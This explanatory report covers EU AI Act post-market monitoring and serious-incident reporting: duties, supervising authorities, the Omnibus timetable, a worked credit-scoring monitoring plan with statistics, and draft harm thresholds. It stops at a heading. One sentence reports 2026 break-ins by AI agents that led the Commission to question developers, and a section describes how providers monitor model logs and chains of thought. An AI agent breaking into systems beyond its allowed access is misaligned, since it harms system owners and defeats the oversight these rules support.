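# Incident reporting and post-market monitoring duties for AI providers

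## What the duties are, who supervises them, and when they apply

Post-market monitoring is a company's work to track how its product behaves in use after release. Incident reporting is the duty to tell a public authority when the product has done serious harm. In the European Union, makers of medical devices and some other regulated goods have long had both duties. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends them to companies that provide certain AI systems and models, which must also correct what went wrong. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed part of the timetable and moved some supervision from national authorities to the EU level.

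### Why testing before release is not enough

A developer can test an AI system before release only against the uses and users it has thought of, so some faults appear later. The AI Act's definition of an AI system covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the system in use may differ slightly from the one that was tested. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) lists bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack among the risks inherent in AI.

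The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, notes that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether, for example, it treated a job applicant unfairly. A single rejected applicant cannot see that a ranking is skewed. The skew shows, if at all, only across thousands of applications, which do not exist until employers use the software.

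The EU based the AI Act on product-safety law. Under that law, a manufacturer must show before sale that a regulated product meets the legal requirements, and national inspectors can later order an unsafe product off the market. The Act uses the same procedures and terms, including conformity assessment, CE marking, withdrawal and recall. Its definition of a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems once they are on the market, relies on Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks.

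After release, the provider first collects and reviews experience from the system's use. If a serious incident has occurred, such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights law, the provider notifies an authority. It then corrects the fault, or the authority orders it to. Under the Act, the purpose of monitoring is "identifying any need to immediately apply any necessary corrective or preventive actions". Reporting aims to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

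Like other product law, the AI Act starts from goods that someone has put on the market. It excludes research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. This boundary is relevant to the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. The Commission has questioned the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

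### Who does what

The Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. If a software company develops a tool that ranks job applications and sells it under its own brand, that company is the provider. The duties to monitor, report and correct fall mainly on it, even if it is based outside the EU. A supermarket chain that buys the tool and runs applications through it is the deployer. The chain sees the rankings every day but does not know how the software produces them. The company that understands the software does not know what it is doing in the chain's hiring office, so much of post-market monitoring consists of getting information from deployers back to providers.

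The national market surveillance authority checks the tool, receives the provider's reports of serious incidents, and can require correction. The European Commission, the EU's executive, issues guidance on the Act and directly supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Under the Act, any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission.

### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

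The Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models and sets different duties for each after release. A model is a component. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

Articles 72 and 73 cover high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because of their use in one of the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because of their role in a product, such as a medical device, that falls under one of the product laws in Annex I. Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system based on a written plan, which forms part of the AI system's technical documentation. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents.

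Articles 72 and 73 do not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, because the EU regulates those products through sectoral laws. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group. The Commission must now add requirements that reflect both articles to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning very capable models whose failures could harm people across the EU. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. The duty depends on the model's capabilities and reach, regardless of how customers use it.

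One incident can trigger both sets of duties. If the CV tool runs on another company's systemic-risk model and a fault in that model leads to a serious incident, the tool's provider could have to report under Article 73 and the model's provider under Article 55. AI agents, which carry out actions such as calling other software, have no category of their own. The Commission considers that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. Neither reporting duty covers an agent that has no high-risk use and runs on a model without systemic risk.

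### Which authority receives the report

Reports about models go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities too. Reports about high-risk systems normally go to the market surveillance authority of the Member State where the incident occurred. The Omnibus took a large group of systems out of that rule. Under the amended Article 75(1), in the official text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, the AI Office has exclusive competence over two groups:

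- AI systems based on a general-purpose model, where the same provider, or providers within the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system;
- AI systems that constitute, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

The national authority remains in charge if the software company builds its CV tool on a model it licenses from another company. If the model's developer builds and sells the tool itself, the AI Office supervises it instead and receives the incident report. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm summary, also lists incident reports among the things the Office will receive.

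The same-provider rule has exceptions. National authorities still supervise systems related to Annex I products, systems for critical infrastructure, and systems for the administration of justice. They also supervise systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, so far as Article 74(6) covers those systems. According to the preamble, the exceptions exist because some sectors already have specialised supervisors. As Article 75(1) is worded, they do not apply to the rule for platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU institutions' own AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

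The AI Office's exclusive competence over a provider extends to the deployer only if both belong to the same undertaking. In the second version of the example, the national authority therefore supervises the supermarket chain, while the AI Office supervises the maker of the chain's software. The Office must promptly pass incident information to the authority of the country where the provider, or its legal representative, is situated. That may not be the country where the harm happened, and Article 75(1a) lists no other national recipient. A national authority that suspects a breach by a provider under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to look into it. The Office then has four months to reply that it will act or explain why it will not.

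National officials asked about this shift during the negotiations, including whether the AI Office would be independent enough. The Commission's answer is in its slides for a December 2025 meeting, included in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It said that the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority but is not one, so it does not have to meet the same independence requirements. This legal answer does not address the practical part of the worry, which is that the Office remains part of a political executive.

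Staffing was the other concern. The Commission estimated that the new role would need 53 additional full-time posts, 15 of them filled through internal redeployment, compared with 117 across the Member States if the work stayed national. In July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36. The figures cover different jobs, so they do not prove a shortfall. The Omnibus adds a promise of "adequate resources" for the Office, subject to the ordinary budget procedure.

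### The timetable after the Omnibus

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from a research organisation on data and technology policy, sets out the dates as amended. Those that matter for monitoring and reporting are these:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act; Commission enforcement powers over models |
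| 2 August 2027 | Compliance deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III rules for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Chapter III rules for high-risk systems under Annex I |

Model providers therefore had duties for a year before they could be fined for breaching them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the penalties chapter began to apply in August 2025, except for the article on fines for these providers.

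The duties were originally due to apply to providers of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. Parliament and Council moved the dates because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than the current dates, but the final law sets only fixed dates. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

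### The dating puzzle

The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is less clear than the table suggests. Article 113 of the Act sets a general start date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions. The amended exception for high-risk AI postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the general obligations of providers and deployers. It does not mention Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX. Read literally, the duties to monitor and report have therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1 and does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

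The Commission addressed the same difficulty while the Omnibus was still a proposal. Its slides for the Council of the European Union use the example of Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions and is also outside Chapter III. The Commission reasoned that no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. Obligations elsewhere in the Act may already apply but "do not yet have practical effect", because nobody is yet subject to them. The same reasoning readily applies to Articles 72 and 73, although the slides do not mention them and concern a draft with a different timing mechanism. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes account of the Omnibus, lists enforcement as starting on 2 August 2026 "for applicable rules", which leaves the point open.

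Other sources are divided. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in products under Annex I, Section A, and treats this date as brought forward. The likely reason is that the old Article 113 delayed the classification of product-related systems, and all the obligations that depend on it, until August 2027, while the new wording contains no such general delay. Read literally, the amendment gave makers of AI-equipped products a year less to comply, although it was meant to give companies more time.

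The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, give later start dates for incident reporting, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which are the same as those for the classification rules.

The Commission's reading is the most convincing of the three, and in practice it leads to the same dates as the Latvian one. A duty on providers of high-risk systems cannot operate without a rule for identifying those systems. Other parts of the Omnibus also fit a later start. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which would be odd if providers had needed such plans since the previous summer. The preamble also aligns the machinery rules modelled on Articles 72 and 73 with the start of the high-risk rules in August 2028. However, a slide presentation about a draft does not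 bind a court, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point authoritatively.

### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) leaves the puzzle with little practical importance. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant Chapter III date, the Act applies to its operators only once the system undergoes significant changes in design after that date. This exemption covers the whole Act, not just Chapter III, so it would seem to free a system on sale in 2026 from Articles 72 and 73 even if the literal reading of Article 113 were right.

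According to the preamble, the exemption for products sold in many copies depends on the day the first unit of a given type and model lawfully reached the EU market. Later units are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. If the software company launches its CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that version for years without monitoring or reporting duties under the Act, but if it launches in January 2028, those duties apply from the first day.

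The Omnibus also made the exempt group larger. The table in SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* shows that the cut-off, previously 2 August 2026, now follows the new deadlines. This adds sixteen months of releases under Annex III and two years under Annex I. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must in any case comply by 2 August 2030. Older models have no open-ended exemption either and must comply by August 2027.

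How much the exemption matters will depend on what counts as a significant change. The closest term the Act defines is "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider that reworks its software every few months may soon lose the exemption, while one that leaves an ageing tool alone could keep it indefinitely. The exemption could therefore discourage providers from updating older systems, even though the law is meant to get faults corrected.

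### How many countries have appointed authorities

By 2 August 2025, Member States had to appoint at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which oversees the organisations that certify high-risk systems. Most missed the deadline. In the latest overall count, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that nine of the 27 had designated both kinds of authority as of 17 June 2026, and twelve had legislative proposals pending.

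A slightly different measure is the number of "single points of contact", the authorities through which others reach a country's AI supervisors. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight on the Commission's list in March. In the summer, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified theirs, while entries for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain awaited a final national decision. Denmark still had no national supervisor on 6 August 2026, four days after the Act became generally applicable, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

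On the Commission's reading of the dates, no provider has to report under Article 73 yet, so no required report has lacked an authority to receive it. From December 2027, that could happen in Member States that have not designated a market surveillance authority. The Commission may open infringement proceedings against those states.

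## Monitoring an AI system or model after release

A provider has to notice a fault before it can report or correct it. For high-risk systems, Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to collect evidence of how its product performs in use, and Article 26 requires deployers to supply part of that evidence. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can follow a separate measure in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. Under all of these rules, the provider decides what to count, how often, and which result should trigger a response.

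### What Article 72 requires

The European Commission's *Article 72* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks, but sets no fixed minimum. A provider whose scoring formula stays the same between releases can reasonably check it less often than one whose system keeps learning from new cases. The European Commission's *Recital 155* specifically cites systems that keep learning as a reason for monitoring.

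The second paragraph requires "active" and "systematic" collection, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The provider must gather and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, from deployers or other sources. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's technical requirements, which a system can fail to do even when its customers are satisfied. The non-binding monitoring guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisor, lists these requirements, which cover data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, information for users, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

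Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems, and according to the recital this includes interaction with other devices and software. Suppose a bank uses one AI tool to read income figures from payslips and another to score loan applicants. If the first tool misreads foreign payslips, the second will give those applicants low scores even though it is working as designed. The maker of the scoring tool can trace the cause only if someone has recorded the inputs as well as the scores.

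The monitoring duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities. A company that sells a facial recognition system to the police may therefore never receive the data that would reveal the system's most serious errors.

The third paragraph covers the written monitoring plan. Because the plan is part of the technical documentation, the provider must write it before putting the system on the market, and so must decide how to look for faults before seeing any in use.

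To prevent duplicate work, the fourth paragraph lets makers of products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, add the AI elements to their existing monitoring plans, as long as the protection is equivalent. Financial institutions have the same option for the systems they provide under point 5 of Annex III, which includes credit scoring.

### From a binding template to guidance

The original Article 72(3), still available on ai-act-law.eu, required the Commission to adopt a binding implementing act by 2 February 2026 with a template for the plan and a list of its elements. The Omnibus removed the power to adopt that act and replaced the act with the guidance and template due by 2 September 2027. Providers still need a plan, but they can choose its form.

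The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* justifies the change on the grounds that the EU should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and that providers should be able to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The European Parliament's summary of the original proposal also describes the change as giving more flexibility. Because providers still need to know how to comply, the preamble adds the guidance and describes the new template as voluntary. The change makes some sense, since AESIA's two running examples are a staff-promotion tool and a smart insulin pump, and it is hard to imagine one form that would suit both.

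Most critics objected to the Omnibus as a whole rather than to this change. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, concludes that the outcome weakens the Act and emboldens industry lobbying. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that providers will have to put less information in the EU's public database, leaving less for regulators and affected people to use. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, supported simplification in January 2026, provided it did not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

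Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that neither Article 72 nor the Code of Practice specifies a method for analysing monitoring data. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, consider the lack of standardised monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap. Without a required list of elements, two makers of similar credit-scoring tools can measure different things, and an authority cannot compare their results. This objection seems sound, but the old template might not have resolved it either, because a list of headings does not ensure that providers measure the same things.

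The template is also now due only three months before the first high-risk rules apply, instead of six. Providers planning a launch for the end of 2027 will probably have to draft their plans without the guidance.

The amended paragraph 4 still describes providers as integrating the AI elements "using the template". Read literally, this requires a medical device maker that extends its existing plan to use the template, but not a provider that writes a separate plan. The guidance would be a natural place to clarify this.

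### What deployers must log and pass on

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the logs should help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's post-market monitoring, and allow deployers to monitor the system's operation.

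The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using it. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months.

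This still leaves the provider short of information. Article 26 contains no general duty to send logs to the provider, so a tool that runs on a customer's own servers can fail there for months without the provider knowing. The logs also don't show whether the system's decisions were right. A log entry for a refused loan contains the score and the time, but not whether the applicant would have repaid. Even for approved loans, a default may come a year later, when a bank that kept its logs for only six months has already deleted the entry. A bank that takes seriously the requirement to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose would keep them longer.

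A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law is treated as having met its duty under the Act to monitor the AI system. Those rules are designed for supervising the bank, so following them may not produce the figures that a software supplier wants. The supplier would do well to ask for these figures both in its instructions for use, which govern how the deployer monitors the system, and in the sales contract.

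Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident can be spread across cloud companies, developers and the businesses that build on a model, so none of them sees everything. Automated monitoring does not fully solve this problem. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure comes from technical operations, where an outage is fairly obvious. Monitors may well miss a larger share of harms such as unfair treatment, but the analysis does not measure this.

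### Monitoring general-purpose models

Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is a monitoring commitment for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It applies only to companies that have signed the Code. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

The measure has a narrower aim than Article 72. Signatories monitor a model to find out whether its systemic risk might have become unacceptable and whether they need to update the model report they gave the AI Office. They gather information on what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what tools and access it has, and what effects it produces. A signatory that also sells products built on its model, such as chatbots, must monitor the model in those products too.

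The Code lists eleven example methods. Signatories must take these into account but need not use all of them. Several collect information from people outside the company through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties, public leaderboards, and regular talks with affected groups. The company can also watch software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for signs of how people use the model, collect information on breaches of its terms of use, or support academic research. The remaining two methods use data that only the provider has, namely logs of the model's inputs and outputs and its chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning hidden from users. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

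Sidhu and colleagues report that providers monitor in layers. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs as they occur, and slower, more thorough classifiers examine the conversations that the filters flag. Providers also periodically review combined logs for patterns that the filters cannot detect.

Such monitoring conflicts with user privacy because a person or an automated system has to read conversations to find some errors, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A company that keeps only metadata, such as the time, length and language of a conversation, may notice a sudden rise in blocked requests, but it will not notice that the model told a patient the wrong dose in a conversation that no filter blocked.

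Under the Code, logging should be "privacy-preserving", but the measure sets no limit on what a provider may store or for how long. Sidhu and colleagues point out that removing names or combining records does not fully protect privacy, because attackers have recovered sensitive information from data treated in this way. A sensible compromise is to scan everything automatically, keep only what the scan flags, and let few people read it, but the provider then loses whatever the scan misses. The Code's preamble warns of this kind of loss, since evidence of an incident may be overwritten or scattered before the provider knows that anything happened. Neither the Code nor the research settles what to keep, and a provider has to defend its choice under data protection law as well as the AI Act.

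### A plan for a credit-scoring system

Suppose a software company sells a credit-scoring tool to twelve banks, and each bank uses it for 2,000 loan applications a month. The tool recommends approval or refusal, and a bank employee decides. Because the provider is not a financial institution, it cannot fit its monitoring into existing financial rules and needs its own plan.

AESIA divides a monitoring system into four parts: processes that collect indicators, storage for them, automated alerts, and a tool for staff to analyse the results. Its indicators cover the AI system, the infrastructure, user actions, and security. The plan below follows that approach. Its figures are all illustrative, since the Act sets none.

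| Measurement | Frequency | Alert threshold | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with missing or impossible data | Daily | More than 2% at any bank | Provider's duty engineer |
| Scores on 500 fixed test applications | Every night | Any change without a recorded release | Provider's release manager |
| Approval rates by sex, and for each of four age bands against the rest | Monthly, per bank | Gap of more than three standard errors | Provider's fairness lead and the bank's credit officer |
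| Employees overruling the tool | Monthly, per bank | Twice the average of the previous quarter | Provider's product manager |
| Defaults within a year of approval | Quarterly | 25% above the forecast | Provider's head of modelling |
| Another person's credit history used for an applicant | Continuously | One confirmed case | Provider's incident manager, who can suspend the tool |
| Complaints about scores | Weekly | Three with the same apparent cause | Provider's incident manager |

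The plan compares approval rates by sex and age because banks normally hold that information. Comparing them by ethnic origin is harder because EU data protection law treats ethnic origin as a special category of data with extra protection. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The Omnibus extends that permission to deployers, so the banks could make the comparison themselves, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

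AESIA's example of the staff-promotion tool shows how the parts work together. A few months after launch, the recorded ethnic mix of the employees it assesses shifts well away from the historical average. The monitoring software emails an alert to the responsible team, which investigates and finds that the tool relies on historical data that makes employees of a certain ethnic origin or gender less likely to be promoted than others with similar qualifications. The team corrects the tool, checks that the correction worked, and documents the case.

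The example depends on some luck, because the alert reacts to changes in the inputs, while the fault was in the historical data. If the ethnic mix had stayed the same, the bias could have continued without any alert. The credit plan therefore compares groups directly every month, as well as tracking changes over time.

### What the numbers can and cannot show

The most serious fault in the table is that the tool scores an applicant on another person's credit history. Suppose this happens once in every 10,000 uses. The chance that *n* uses pass without a case is 0.9999 to the power *n*, which is 37% after 10,000 uses and 5% after about 30,000. The provider therefore needs to observe about 30,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Dividing 3 by the rate of the fault gives approximately the same number.

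A single bank would need fifteen months to process 30,000 applications, while the twelve banks together need less than six weeks. The provider therefore has a good reason to pool their data.

If the provider observes 30,000 uses and finds no case, it can state with 95% confidence that the fault occurs no more often than about once in 10,000 uses. The fault may still exist, and at the banks' combined volume, a rate of one in 10,000 would affect two or three applicants every month. The calculation assumes that the provider would recognise every case. If its checks catch only half of them, it needs 60,000 uses without a detected case to support the same claim. If it finds one case in 30,000 uses, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 1.2 million to one in 5,400.

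A provider needs to check far fewer applications if it knows which applicants a fault is likely to affect. If the fault affects only people with a foreign credit history, who make up 1% of applicants, the same overall rate means it affects one in every hundred of them. Closely checking about 300 of their applications then gives the provider a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

Comparing groups involves a different calculation. Suppose that in one month a bank receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and approves 62% of the men and 55% of the women. The standard error, which measures how far the gap would typically vary by chance, comes from the combined approval rate of 58.5%:

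√(0.585 × 0.415 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

The gap of 7 points is therefore about 3.2 standard errors. If men and women had the same chance of approval, a gap this large in either direction would occur in only about 1.5 of every 1,000 such comparisons. With 100 applicants in each group, the same percentages would be just one standard error apart, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

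The result justifies an investigation, but it does not prove discrimination. The men who applied that month may have had higher incomes or smaller debts, or the bank's employees may have overruled the tool more often for one group. The next step is to compare men and women with similar finances, and to compare the tool's recommendations with the final decisions. The data are consistent with a gap of anywhere from about 3 to 11 points. Equal approval rates would not rule out discrimination either, since the tool could be refusing women who are better risks than the men it approves.

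Counts of complaints need similar care. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the number of reported incidents depends on three things: how readily people report them, how widely people use the system, and how often each use causes harm. Suppose the banks pass on 12 complaints about wrong scores from 60,000 applications in spring, and 18 from 120,000 in autumn. The number has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 2 to 1.5 per 10,000. In the scheme the researchers propose, growing use with falling harm per use is classed as "mitigating", which calls for continued monitoring rather than an urgent response. This classification is sound only if applicants were equally likely to complain in both periods. If one bank hid its complaints form in the summer, the improvement may not be real. Under the scheme, analysts don't classify the trend when the evidence is too thin even for a rough estimate.

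### How monitoring fails

The evidence from 30,000 uses applies only to the version that produced it, so it may not hold after an update. If the company releases a new version every month, each version goes through 24,000 applications, and the chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 fault before the next release is 91%. With two releases a month, the chance falls to 70%. The company knows when it releases a new version, but if it builds the tool on a model licensed from another developer, that developer may change the model without telling it. The nightly run of 500 fixed applications is meant to catch such changes. Because the applications stay the same, a different score means that something in the system has changed.

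Missing outcomes are harder to deal with. The banks learn whether the people they approve repay their loans, but never whether the people they refuse would have. If the tool wrongly refuses reliable applicants, its default figures will still look excellent. Mengesha and colleagues say that a basic problem with incident counts is that sparse or missing data gets treated as an absence of harm. A provider can reduce the problem by having experienced loan officers reassess a random sample of refusals without seeing the score. A bank could also approve a small random sample of borderline applicants and track their repayments, which gives better evidence but costs money when those applicants default. At a minimum, each figure should appear next to the share of cases with a known outcome, so that nobody reads missing data as a zero.

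Alerts can also fail because nobody responds to them. In the credit example, the provider may assume that the bank is handling an unusual gap in approvals, while the bank assumes that the gap is a software problem. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. They need a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervention, and a way to escalate the problem. Many also cannot show that their retention policies cover the AI system's logs or that anyone knows how to retrieve them.

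Too many alerts have much the same effect as alerts without an owner. The plan makes sixty comparisons of approval rates a month, five at each of twelve banks. With a threshold of two standard errors, chance alone would produce nearly three false alarms a month, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. A threshold of three standard errors would reduce false alarms to about two a year. But a real gap of seven percentage points between 1,000 men and 1,000 women would cross that higher threshold in only about 57% of months. Combining three months of data brings such a gap to about 5.5 standard errors, so the fairness lead should also run the comparison on quarterly figures.

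## Deciding whether an event is a serious incident

When an alert turns out to be a real fault, the provider has to decide whether to report it. Under the AI Act, only a "serious incident" triggers that duty, and most faults never become one. According to Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health;
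- a disruption in how critical infrastructure runs or is managed, if it is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that exist to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not define "incident" on its own. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which deals with high-risk systems, an incident can be a wrong classification, a significant drop in accuracy, temporary downtime or unexpected behaviour. A malfunction is a system's failure to work as intended or to reach the performance stated in its technical documentation, and the Commission does not strictly distinguish between the two terms. Almost any fault meets this part of the test, so whether it is reportable usually depends on the harm.

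The European Commission consulted on the draft guidance from 26 September to 7 November 2025. The consultation form, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, describes the text as a working document that does not prejudge the final decision. The consultation page offers only the draft, and the Commission does not seem to have published a final version, so the thresholds below are provisional.

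### The four kinds of harm

The Commission adapted its list of serious harms to health from its guidance on medical devices. The list includes life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, and permanent or temporary impairment of a body function, so a broken wrist that heals completely could count. It also includes surgery or other treatment needed to prevent such harm. A psychological illness is serious if it keeps someone from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning.

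Critical infrastructure is whatever an essential service, such as the electricity supply, needs to run. A disruption is serious if, for example, it puts lives in imminent danger, destroys key facilities or disrupts social and economic activity. To count as a serious incident, the disruption must also be irreversible, which is a much harder condition to meet. The European Commission's examples are patient records that nobody can reconstruct, contaminated soil, and a substation that would take years to replace. A six-hour blackout would not qualify on its own, however much it cost.

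The draft leaves providers little to report in this category. Article 73(9) limits reports about some high-risk systems to breaches of fundamental rights, because other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties. The Commission applies this limit to AI safety components in energy, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure. The CER Directive on the resilience of critical entities and the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity cover those sectors. If a fault in an AI system wrecked a substation, it would meet the definition of a serious incident, but the system's provider would not have to report it under Article 73.

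This reading has a weakness, because a company that sells control software but runs no infrastructure may have no duty under either of the two directives. As DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains, the directives place their duties on the operators of essential infrastructure and base them on whether a service failed, whatever the technical cause. If the AI Act does not require a report from the software company either, the authorities depend on the operator to work out that the software was at fault.

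The Commission reads the fundamental rights category narrowly, although the category does not contain the word "serious". Under its reading, an infringement is reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. The Commission argues that without this limit, authorities would receive reports that require no action.

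The practical argument is good, but the Act's wording gives it limited support. The legislators wrote "serious" into the other three categories and left it out of this one. The OECD, whose definitions the Commission tries to follow, does require a "serious" violation or breach in its definition of a serious AI incident. A court could conclude that the EU omitted the word deliberately. The draft also gives no number for "large scale", so a provider that finds forty unlawful rejections has to guess whether they qualify.

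The draft treats property damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the item for its intended purpose. The repair cost or loss in value is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price, which is €1,500 for a delivery van bought for €30,000. Using a percentage can give odd results, since a ruined €60 kettle meets the test while a €150,000 repair to a €4 million machine that still runs does not. The Commission partly corrects for this by telling providers to consider the scale and monetary value of the harm, the cultural significance of the property, and the effect on people's livelihoods.

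To assess environmental harm, the Commission relies on EU directives on environmental liability and environmental crime. Providers should consider the condition of the area beforehand and how lasting, extensive and reversible the damage is. The draft gives contamination and disrupted ecosystems as examples, but the list is unfinished and ends with a placeholder.

### When a fault has caused the harm

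The draft uses a "but for" test, under which a fault caused the harm if the harm, in the form it took, would not have happened without the fault. The link can be indirect, so a human decision between the output and the harm does not necessarily break it. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical image, and a physician relies on the reading and gives the wrong treatment. In another, a recruiter considers only the applicants that a biased filter has let through.

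The Commission limits this to systems used for their intended purpose or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes harm that results from users' "unexpected errors". For example, a provider should foresee that a doctor may trust a plausible but wrong reading of a lung scan, but it could hardly foresee the doctor running the lung software on a photograph of a rash.

According to the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), a provider must report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", so it does not need proof. The draft makes this threshold less clear, because its test is met if the harm would have been "reasonably likely" or "more probable" not to occur without the fault. "More probable" suggests a chance above 50%, while a reasonable likelihood could be lower.

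An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose doctors working without software overlook 5% of a certain kind of tumour, and 20% when the software wrongly reports a clear scan. A doctor overlooks a tumour after such an error, and the delay seriously harms the patient. If the error never makes doctors more careful, the chance that it made the difference is

(20% − 5%) / 20% = 75%.

That satisfies either standard. If the software's error raises the share of overlooked tumours only from 5% to 8%, the chance that the error caused any given oversight is 3/8, or 37.5%. The provider would have no duty to report under a "more probable" standard, but it could well have one under "reasonable likelihood", the phrase used in the Act. Reporting is therefore safer.

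### Objections to the draft

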